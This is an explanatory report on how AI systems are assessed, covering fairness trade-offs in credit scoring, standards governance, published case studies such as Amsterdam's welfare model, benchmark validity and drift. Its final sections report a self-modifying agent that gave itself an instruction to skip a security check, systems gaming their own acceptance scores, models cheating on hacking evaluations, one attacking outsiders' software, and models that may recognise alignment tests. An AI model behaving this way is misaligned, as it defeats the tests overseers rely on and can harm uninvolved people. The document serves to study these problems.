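The frameworks call for somebody in the organisation to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the risks that remain. They also call for the organisation to consider the risks both to the people affected and to itself. Unfair lending, for example, harms the applicant and the bank's reputation. Considering the bank's reputation may encourage management to take the problem seriously, but it could also distort the decision, because a harm that nobody is likely to discover is unlikely to damage that reputation.

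### Broader rules for trade-offs

The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines contain a more general rule. The developer should identify the interests at stake, acknowledge any trade-off openly, and assess the risk it creates for ethical principles and fundamental rights. Whoever makes the decision must document the reasons, be accountable for it, and keep reviewing it. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off.

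This last provision sets a minimum. Above it, the guidelines describe how to decide but leave the content of the decision open. They would therefore not help the bank choose among X, Y and Z, but they would require it to record why it chose one and who was responsible. They go further than the Fraunhofer rule in advising against the use of an application that falls below the minimum. Under the Fraunhofer rule, an application that fails the assessment only loses the right to be called trustworthy.

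Many developers may not weigh conflicting principles against each other at all. Sanderson and colleagues warn that developers tend to resolve a conflict haphazardly, by letting one principle dominate. This amounts to a strict priority order that no one has argued for. A team that always reports accuracy first, for example, may never notice that it has chosen to rank accuracy above other principles.

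In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), Sanderson and a partly different group of co-authors compared five approaches, from rudimentary to complex, and concluded that none would suit every organisation. They proposed three steps: look for conflicts before they cause trouble, rank and weight the requirements, and justify and document the decision. The first step is the most useful addition, because a bank that discovers a conflict after training its model will be tempted to defend the model it already has. The second step still leaves the bank to set its own weights.

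### Should there be a single score?

The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who has compared American and European approaches to regulating AI risk, objects to adding up risks. She argues that nobody can put a number on the violation of a fundamental right, and that a regulator who thinks in totals will accept trade-offs for society as a whole while neglecting the individuals who are harmed and whether anyone compensates them.

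The credit model shows how this can happen. It currently makes 860 correct decisions in group A and 800 in group B, or 83% overall. Suppose a new version gets 60 more right in group A and 20 fewer in group B. Overall accuracy rises to 85%, so a report that gave only that figure would show an improvement. If the 20 new mistakes are all wrong refusals, 20 people who would have repaid now get no loan, and the gains in group A don't help them.

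The case for a single indicator starts with buyers, who cannot distinguish a trustworthy system from one that merely has good advertising, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares this to the used-car market in the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where buyers who cannot recognise a good car refuse to pay extra for one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good.

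Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore want independent bodies to certify AI systems and publish results that let buyers rank them. They scored ten existing instruments, including the AI Act and NIST's framework, and found that only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, sent buyers a strong signal, and that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. They would require such evidence for the higher levels of certification.

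Papakonstantinou and colleagues model their indicator partly on LEED, a rating system for green buildings. A building collects points for energy, water, materials and other features, and can reach one of four levels without a perfect score on any feature. LEED shows that a simple label can influence a market. But a points total has the weakness that Kaminski describes, because water-saving taps can make up for poor insulation. That may be tolerable in a building, but it is less so in lending, where good documentation would offset unfair refusals in the score. Papakonstantinou and colleagues do not specify how their indicator would combine the requirements, which is the point in dispute.

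Research on organisations gives another reason to be cautious about single scales. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about how their organisations use AI to write software. Two of the researchers had previously developed a five-level maturity scale, but the group came to think that a single scale hid more than it showed. They replaced it with a profile of eight dimensions, in which a higher level is not automatically better. For example, a few controls may be enough for an organisation that gives AI little freedom but leave one that gives it a lot of freedom in danger. The study concerns organisations rather than AI systems under test, and the researchers have not yet tested the idea quantitatively, but a single scale has much the same problem in both cases.

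A certifier could base a simple label on a system's highest risk instead of its average. It could award the top level only if no requirement has a risk above 2, and the next level only if none has a risk above 3. Y would earn the second level, and X and Z would earn neither. Buyers could compare systems quickly, and no company could offset a bad result on fairness with a good one on transparency. The certifier could also publish the separate scores for buyers with particular needs.

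This would not fully answer Kaminski. Each score already sums up the experience of many people, so the fairness score could hide the 20 refused applicants even before anyone combined it with the others. A fairness limit that applied to every group separately would make them visible as a group. Each of them would still need a way to challenge the decision and get redress, which no score provides.

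### Who should decide?

Someone has to set each rule's weights, limits or order. In the Fraunhofer procedure and the draft European standard on bias, the provider does most of this. A bank in that role, for example, knows its customers, its data and what its model can do, but it also pays for improvements and profits from a lenient limit.

Standards bodies have wider technical knowledge and no single product to defend. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI Act's standards. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) describes the dilemma that critics see for such bodies. Their experts arguably lack the legitimacy to settle questions of value themselves, but if they look for a consensus among companies, consumer groups and others with opposed interests, they may never find one. The likely result is a standard that is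 either too vague to guide anyone or too detailed to fit the variety of systems and societies it has to cover.

Outsiders also find it hard to learn who makes these choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to name the experts' employers, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. When the group had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations, the Commission replied that the department responsible held no documents showing them.

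In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described its control over standards. It requests them, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they involve small companies and civil society. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 without a vote. The Commission checks each finished standard against the law before citing it in the Official Journal, and it can refuse to cite it. The European Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards. But the Commission maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and complies with the law.

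That boundary is hard to draw for the questions in this section. Whether a specification accepts a gap of 5 or 12 points determines how many people in group B wrongly lose a loan, even though the number looks like technical content. The Act contains no figure that the Commission could check that limit against.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed their work in a meaningful way. But she stressed that procedures for writing such important rules should be transparent, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to make their procedures more so. Two days later, her office announced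 these suggestions as a request, under the title *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Because she found no fault, the campaign group got much less than it had asked for, and greater openness now depends on how hard the Commission presses the standards bodies.

A regulator or parliament has the best claim to settle questions of value, because voters can hold it to account. But it is slow, and a law that fixed weights for credit scoring might be out of date by the time it applied. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to a possible compromise in Connecticut, whose governor signed a law in June 2026 for a pilot programme. The state will define safety and governance objectives, and independent organisations will check whether AI systems meet them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that certifiers can fall under the influence of the industry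 they inspect, so they need oversight too.

In all ten instruments that Papakonstantinou and colleagues examined, the people a system affects most have the least say. Only UNESCO's impact assessment has a real procedure for involving them, and even that doesn't turn their views into measurable targets. Loan applicants know things that an engineer may overlook, such as how long a wrong refusal keeps a family in a damp flat. But they cannot be expected to choose between equal opportunity and predictive parity from a list of formulas, and they will not all agree, because a limit that helps group B may make loans more expensive for everyone.

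They can, however, judge what harm is tolerable. A regulator could therefore consult applicants and set minimum levels for lending models. Standards bodies could define how to measure those levels, and each bank could choose any model that passes. If the minimums were 2 for fairness and 3 for robustness, only Z would pass, and it is the hardest model to explain. Applicants might well object and ask for a minimum of 3 for transparency too. None of the three models would then pass, and the bank would have to train a fourth or leave the decisions to its staff.

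## What happened when real systems were assessed?

Few organisations publish the results when they assess an AI system, and fewer publish what happened once people used it. The fullest public record is of Smart Check, a model the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants, and stopped the trial in November 2023.

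### Smart Check before the pilot

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first check. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

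Journalists later obtained the code and had the city run their own tests on its data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the history; it is the Pulitzer Center's republication of the article Lighthouse Reports wrote with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

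Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, one of the readable models described earlier. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The city measured fairness by the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Equal shares would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with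 a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

Other metrics gave a different picture of the same model:

| Metric for the first version | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
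| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three metrics and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating. Because these rates differ, equalising the city's metric perfectly would not have equalised the risk of being wrongly flagged. Among applicants who needed no investigation, the model would still have flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, because the same share of mistakes would have fallen on a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

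The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, much as the Fraunhofer catalogue suggests. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags.

Two other gaps grew: the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the last metric in the table, and the model's existing bias against full-time parents. The city missed the second because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling the trade-off between metrics mathematically guaranteed.

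### The live pilot

In internal tests the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, so the city went ahead. Between June and August 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified. The bias also came back in the opposite direction:

| Who or what did the first check | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
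|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women, Dutch nationals |
| First version, on past applications | Men, non-Dutch nationals |
| Corrected version, on past applications | Full-time parents; almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationals |
| Corrected version, live | Women, Dutch nationals, applicants with children |

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If 7% was also the true share of applications that needed investigating, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have had only about a 9% chance of needing investigation, rather than the 56% chance they would have had in a population where half needed it. A higher cut-off could have solved this problem.

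The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Women were 22% more likely than men to get a wrongful flag, but chance could account for some of that. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The investigators' judgment may also have affected the result, since they decided which flags were wrong, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

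The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model did no better is based on the caseworkers' earlier record with different applicants.

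### Why Amsterdam stopped

The project's managers wanted about another year of testing. But they could not say "definitely" that the model did not discriminate, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city, which had hoped to save €2.4 million a year, estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

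Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city was also choosing a biased process. He had a point, because the city had demanded proof of fairness from the model but never from its staff. Still, the decision to stop looks right even leaving aside the model's bias, because the model led to more investigations without finding errors more reliably, and so had no benefit to justify its risks.

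The city's process checks had not predicted this result. The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project.

The main objection came from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates. The city removed age and several other variables at the council's urging. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council objected to building the model at all, so reducing the gap between groups could not resolve its objection.

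### Fairness and robustness on one credit dataset

Smart Check's testers concentrated on fairness and accuracy. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés et al., AIES 2025) measured fairness, robustness and explainability on the same data. Its credit case used a public set of 1,000 German loan records, not a bank's working system.

They trained a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and then tried several corrections. Two of them had these effects, in percentage points:

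| Correction | Age: gap in approvals | Age: gap in error rates | Gender: gap in approvals | Gender: gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 27.4 | 4.1 | 20.0 |
| For equal approval rates | 1.0 | 21.9 | 4.9 | 23.5 |
| For equal error rates | 0.4 | 29.5 | 0.6 | 5.8 |

The first correction narrowed both gaps between younger and older applicants but widened both when applied to gender. The second worked well for gender, but for age it slightly widened the gap in error rates, which it was meant to narrow. This may be because the test set included so few younger applicants. Only about 150 of the 1,000 applicants were under 25, so a test set of 15% of the records would contain about 22 of them.

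Teixeira and colleagues also combined five fairness metrics into one weighted score. For age, the second correction reduced the bias on that score from 7.3% to 3.7%, even though the gap in error rates had grown. A reader who saw only the combined score would conclude that the correction had worked.

To test robustness, they trained a generator to alter applications slightly so that a model would misjudge them. They measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one, where 50% is guessing. Their robustness score divides the result under attack by the result without it. The last column below instead shows how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

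| Model | Unaltered | Under attack | Robustness score | Advantage over guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 66.0% | 51.0% | 77% | 6% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 60.3% | 67% | 25% |
| Logistic regression | 86.1% | 53.9% | 63% | 11% |
| Neural network | 89.2% | 55.7% | 62% | 15% |
| Support vector machine | 95.5% | 52.9% | 55% | 6% |

The decision tree gets the best robustness score because its performance was already low and had little room to fall. Under attack, it performed worst of the five models. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that weak models can score well in this way, but think it matters little because developers would discard them early. That doesn't much help a bank that has to choose a model on several requirements at once. On these figures, the random forest, which combines many decision trees, would be the better choice.

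The audit found that correcting a model for bias does not always preserve its robustness. This would be a conflict between two requirements that many frameworks test separately. But the published robustness scores leave out the corrected models, so the size of the loss is unknown.

The explanations were even less clear. One passage lists gender as a factor in refusals, while another says it had little influence. An auditor would have to determine how much gender mattered before telling applicants why the model refused them.

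The audit's second case covered more than 16,000 news articles on Russia's war in Ukraine. The researchers compared the outlets' wording and treated any outlet that diverged from most others as possibly untrustworthy. Because this method measures agreement rather than truth, an outlet that was first to report something correctly would look suspicious.

### A trial certification

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify an existing system with the Fraunhofer catalogue. They chose RIOT, a 2018 art installation in which a film changes with the emotion that software detects in a viewer's face through a webcam. The software, EmoPy, is open source, but the developers were no longer working on the project, so the researchers had to assume which model the installation used and which four emotions it recognised.

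They rated the protection requirement as medium for fairness, reliability, data protection, and autonomy and control, and low for the other two dimensions. They then examined two of the four in depth:

- Reliability was certifiable if someone improved the documentation and tested robustness.
- Fairness was not certifiable, because the developers had defined neither the groups at risk nor any metric, and had done too little to look for bias.

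The researchers report no specific conflict between these dimensions. Fairness failed on its own, so the catalogue's rule for justifying conflicts did not apply. In a normal certification, they would have sent the findings to the developers and assessed the improved system, but here the process ended with a refusal.

The trial provides more evidence about the catalogue than about the installation. Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough, and especially useful for separating the model from the software around it. But it was slow to work through, contained some nearly duplicate questions, and gave little guidance on how to answer its questions. It also relied on documents and never required them to examine the code directly. The refusal on fairness therefore means that nobody had shown the system to be fair, and is not evidence that it treated any group worse.

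A pass would not have proved compliance with the AI Act either, because Fraunhofer completed the catalogue before the Act was final (*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

### A tool that listens to emergency calls

Z-Inspection is an assessment method that relies on discussion among experts from different fields. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applied it to software that Copenhagen's emergency service was already using to recognise cardiac arrest. The team included philosophers, social scientists, lawyers, doctors and engineers, and looked for ethical trade-offs as well as technical faults.

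*To explain or not to explain?* reports that cardiac arrests made up less than 1% of the city's emergency calls and that dispatchers recognised about 75% of them. Better recognition could bring a large benefit, because every minute without chest compressions reduces the patient's chance of survival. The software transcribed each call as it happened, and a second model used the transcript to predict whether the call involved a cardiac arrest. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the software did not show the reasons for its predictions.

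This puts a dispatcher in a difficult position, as an example with made-up error rates shows. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 calls are cardiac arrests, and the software detects 85% of them but also raises an alarm in 2% of the other calls. It would give 850 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. A dispatcher would often be wrong to follow an alarm, but would lose the benefit of the software by ignoring them all. An explanation for each alarm might help the dispatcher decide, but reading it takes time the patient may not have. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more patients.

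The team's independence is open to question. Zicari and colleagues describe the assessors as independent, but the OECD's *Assessing the trustworthiness of the use of machine learning* (2023) calls the exercise a self-assessment that independent experts conducted jointly with the system's main stakeholder. Blomberg and Christensen, who co-wrote the paper, worked for Copenhagen's emergency service and had already run a randomised trial of machine learning for its dispatchers (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Insiders bring access and knowledge that outsiders lack, but they also have a stake in the result.

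### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation began pairing companies and public bodies that used generative AI with outside testers. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the experience of 17 deployers and 16 testing firms from nine jurisdictions. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot and an assistant for detecting money laundering. Almost all were already in use, though some only by selected users.

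Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, named in 13 of the 17 cases. Access to the software and confidentiality rules each caused problems in five cases. Getting enough of the experts' time was a problem in four, and in three the application's answers varied so much that the testers struggled to repeat their results.

Testers also had to decide what a metric meant. A "faithfulness" score, for example, can measure whether a source supports each statement in a summary, or only whether the source contradicts any of them. A summary with an invented detail might fail the first test and pass the second. Average scores could also hide serious errors. If a summary of a colonoscopy report gets the number of polyps wrong, a doctor may have to reject it even if the rest is good, so testers at Changi General Hospital checked the extracted facts separately from the final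 recommendation.

The airport chatbot is the clearest example of conflicting requirements. One testing firm tried thousands of times to provoke harmful answers. Another looked for several kinds of failure, including cases where the chatbot refused to answer questions it should have.

Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, which is too few to rule out rare failures. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts. One contributor to the report mistakenly states that about 10,000 are enough, but 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing such a failure even once.

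The organisers did not ask for the test results, so the pilot shows how companies tested their systems but not how well the systems performed. Participants wanted standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same outcome, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes projects of up to three months that end in a published case study or report, but not in regulatory approval.

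### Interviews with the people behind a system

Testing an application's output cannot show whether anyone wanted the application. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for outside assessors, who first interview managers, designers, developers, users and, ideally, people affected by the system. They then rate each stage of the project from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"), once for how the team worked and once for the result.

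The researchers tried the assessment on two systems. One was a tool that tagged documents in a large private company. They interviewed four employees and found that managers had pushed for the project because they wanted to show that the company was doing something with AI. The team had little evidence that the idea was feasible and had not properly consulted the intended users. One designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". The company never put the tool into use.

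The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. Seven people took part in the interviews. One of the system's users wanted to know how the model affected people later in the process, but had no way to find out.

These findings are useful, but the trials tested only part of the prototype. The researchers did not collect data, performance figures or documentation from either system, although the method is supposed to assess results as well as process. They also used the first system to develop the rating scale, so they tried a nearly finished method only on the second. They reported no conflict between requirements such as fairness and robustness in either trial, but interviews alone would be unlikely to measure one.

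The researchers also asked six experts for their opinion of the method. Most thought it was sound, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest assessing a project early, when stopping it costs less.

### What testing found and what live use added

Most of the conflicts found before live use were between measures calculated from the same data. Amsterdam's correction narrowed one fairness gap and widened others, and the credit audit found that fairness corrections could reduce robustness. Testers could find such conflicts only if they measured both sides. Amsterdam had no figure for parents, so its testers could not see that the correction left them worse off.

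The testing itself created another conflict, between checking for bias and protecting personal data. Amsterdam could not hand over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. This protected applicants, but the journalists had to trust the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Confidentiality limited some of Singapore's testers in a similar way.

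Amsterdam learned only through live use that its correction did not last and that the model did not reduce investigations. The city had accepted a compromise based on past applications, and it failed with new ones. Neither problem was a new conflict between requirements. The damage stayed small because the pilot had a fixed end date and an official was willing to stop it.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Organisations that allow outsiders to publish an assessment are probably more careful than most. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. In several of the other assessments, the assessors were also trying out a method they had designed themselves.

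Published measurements cover both Smart Check and the Copenhagen software before and during live use. Researchers tested the Copenhagen software on recorded calls before Blomberg and colleagues ran their trial on live calls. A reliable failure rate would require such measurements for many more systems, including those that passed their tests and stayed in service.

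## What does a passed test leave open?

Suppose the bank's credit model finally meets every tolerance, in a test on so many applicants that chance can't explain the result. A customer can conclude that the bank will treat her fairly next year only if the metric measures fairness, the model and its applicants stay roughly as they were, the developers didn't fit the model to the test, and someone competent and independent ran the test. Language models add a further difficulty, because some may behave differently when they recognise a test.

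### Does the metric measure the requirement?

Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly, so they infer it from people's answers to test questions. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the property it is meant to measure. Tests of AI systems also depend on construct validity, since nobody can observe fairness or robustness directly either.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

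| What the benchmark's developers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned properties whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. A benchmark without evidence of validity may still be valid, but its users have to assume it is.

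In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often failed this check. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks were too similar to show that the two kinds measure separate abilities.

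One of the bias benchmarks, BBQ, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. To find out which weakness the score reflects, Desai and colleagues calculated

relabelling statistic = average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

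where ρ is the correlation between two rankings. A positive result means that the benchmark has more in common with the reasoning benchmarks. For BBQ's accuracy score, the result was 0.15, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.23. This matters because that score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was more similar to tests of knowledge. Models predict who earns more than $50,000, as in the census data described earlier, and are scored on demographic parity. A model that has learned how unequal incomes are may produce a larger gap between groups in its predictions and so get a worse score.

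The scoring method also had a surprisingly strong effect. Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks that use a language model as judge from all the others, and found that benchmarks with the same scoring method tended to produce similar rankings, while testing the same property did not predict similar rankings.

These results don't prove that the benchmarks are bad. A property such as bias may have several largely unrelated parts, so valid benchmarks could disagree. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks at once and may explain part of BBQ's link to reasoning. If it does, BBQ's accuracy score would still be a poor measure of bias, because a developer could improve it by making the model more capable.

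The best remedy is to run the relabelling test before relying on a benchmark. Producing the original data took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, but Desai and colleagues have published the data, so the developer of a new benchmark only needs to run the benchmark on some of the same models. Developers of a framework that assigns benchmarks to legal requirements, such as COMPL-AI, could run the same test on each assignment.

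### When the system or its surroundings change

A test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because of the concept drift described earlier. Suppose a recession reduces the share of group B who would repay from 60% to 45%, while the model still approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Of every 1,000 applicants from group B, it now approves 360 who will repay and 110 who won't. The share of approved applicants from the group who default rises from 14% to 23%.

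The equal-opportunity gap is still 10 points, so a bank that monitored only this gap would miss the problem. Defaults would eventually reveal it, but they take months or years to appear. The approval rate falls at once, from 56% to 47%. A useful monitoring plan therefore combines early signs, such as approval rates and applicants' incomes, with the slower measurements that matter more. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a national research programme, warns that many systems go into use without a clear plan for continued evaluation. In Amsterdam's live pilot, the city's correction for bias failed within three months.

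The EU's AI Act deals with change in two ways. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect data on performance throughout the system's life and check that it still complies. It also requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, sets out the definition. The change must be one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and it must either affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. For the bank, that would probably mean:

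| Change | Does it create a new system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that the first assessment covered | No | The bank planned it |
| Adding a year of current-account payments as inputs | Probably | Unplanned, and likely to affect the duties on data and accuracy |
| Using the model for mortgages | Yes, unless already assessed | The intended purpose changes |
| A recession | No | The system itself hasn't changed |

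The recession could do the most damage of the four, but only monitoring would detect it. Planned changes are another weak point, because a provider can make many updates without a new assessment if it describes them broadly enough beforehand.

Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that it is still the same system. Many clinicians disagree, partly because the explanations have become useless.

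Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its trustworthiness requirements and its level of performance on them. By that standard, the hospital has a new system unless the provider had planned for these changes. The criterion is helpful because it covers more than accuracy. Taken literally, though, it is too strict, since even an improvement would make the system a new one. The criterion would need a tolerance for each requirement.

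It is also unclear whether a test of one installation covers another. In Ferrario's example, the provider has licensed the system to twelve institutions, and the Act has no rule on whether a customised copy counts as the same system. A bank that buys a credit model tested at another bank should therefore repeat the tests on its own applicants.

Some AI agents rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on such a system. Tampered practice tasks led the system to give itself a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further practice on clean ones. Testing the first version would not have revealed this. Pu and colleagues argue that changing how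 a system improves itself can invalidate earlier tests, so testers would have to repeat them after each such change. They also argue that operators should be able to restore an earlier version.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can produce a misleading test result without intending to cheat. Suppose the bank trains 20 versions of its model, all with a true equal-opportunity gap of 10 points, and tests them on the same 2,000 applicants. If the versions make their mistakes on unrelated applicants, the measured gaps will scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, and the smallest of the 20 will average about 6.4 points. If the bank picks that version and reports its result, it will have reported the measurement accurately, but the true gap for future applicants will still be 10 points.

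Real versions of one model share many of their mistakes, which weakens this effect. But developers may try hundreds of versions, adjusting each one based on the last result. Bean and colleagues point out that the same thing happens across a whole field. When many researchers compete on one benchmark, the methods that suit it survive. The questions themselves can also appear in a language model's training data, since popular benchmarks are all over the internet.

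GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, had been public since 2021 when researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty. They tested models on both sets and reported the results in 2024 in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to drop further, which suggests that some of them had partly memorised those problems. Some image classifiers had larger drops in Croce and Hein's retests, described earlier.

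A system that updates itself can tune itself to a test without a developer. Pu and colleagues cite research in which the scores a system used to accept its own updates rose while its correctness on an outside measure fell. A model can also cheat during a test by bypassing the task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

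The usual remedy is a hidden test, in which the assessor keeps some cases secret and the developer learns the result only after choosing a final version. Each further attempt reveals a little about the hidden cases, so the assessor also has to limit attempts or replace the cases regularly. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions unpublished and adding a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, to the published ones. Developers can use the string to filter the test out of their training data, and testers can use it to check whether they did.

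With a hidden test, the developer can't check whether the cases are correct, and scores from different years are harder to compare when the cases change. A bank testing a lending system can get fresh cases by waiting for new applicants. It should choose its final version first, then test only that version on the new applicants.

### Models that recognise a test

Hiding the questions doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluation of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to tamper with the software of people who had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which the institute published in October, included 100 simulated scenarios that tested whether eight models would do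 something similar.

Mythos 5 attempted an attack on outsiders in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while three of Anthropic's more recent models did so in 1% or less. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they keep to their intended goals and limits. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

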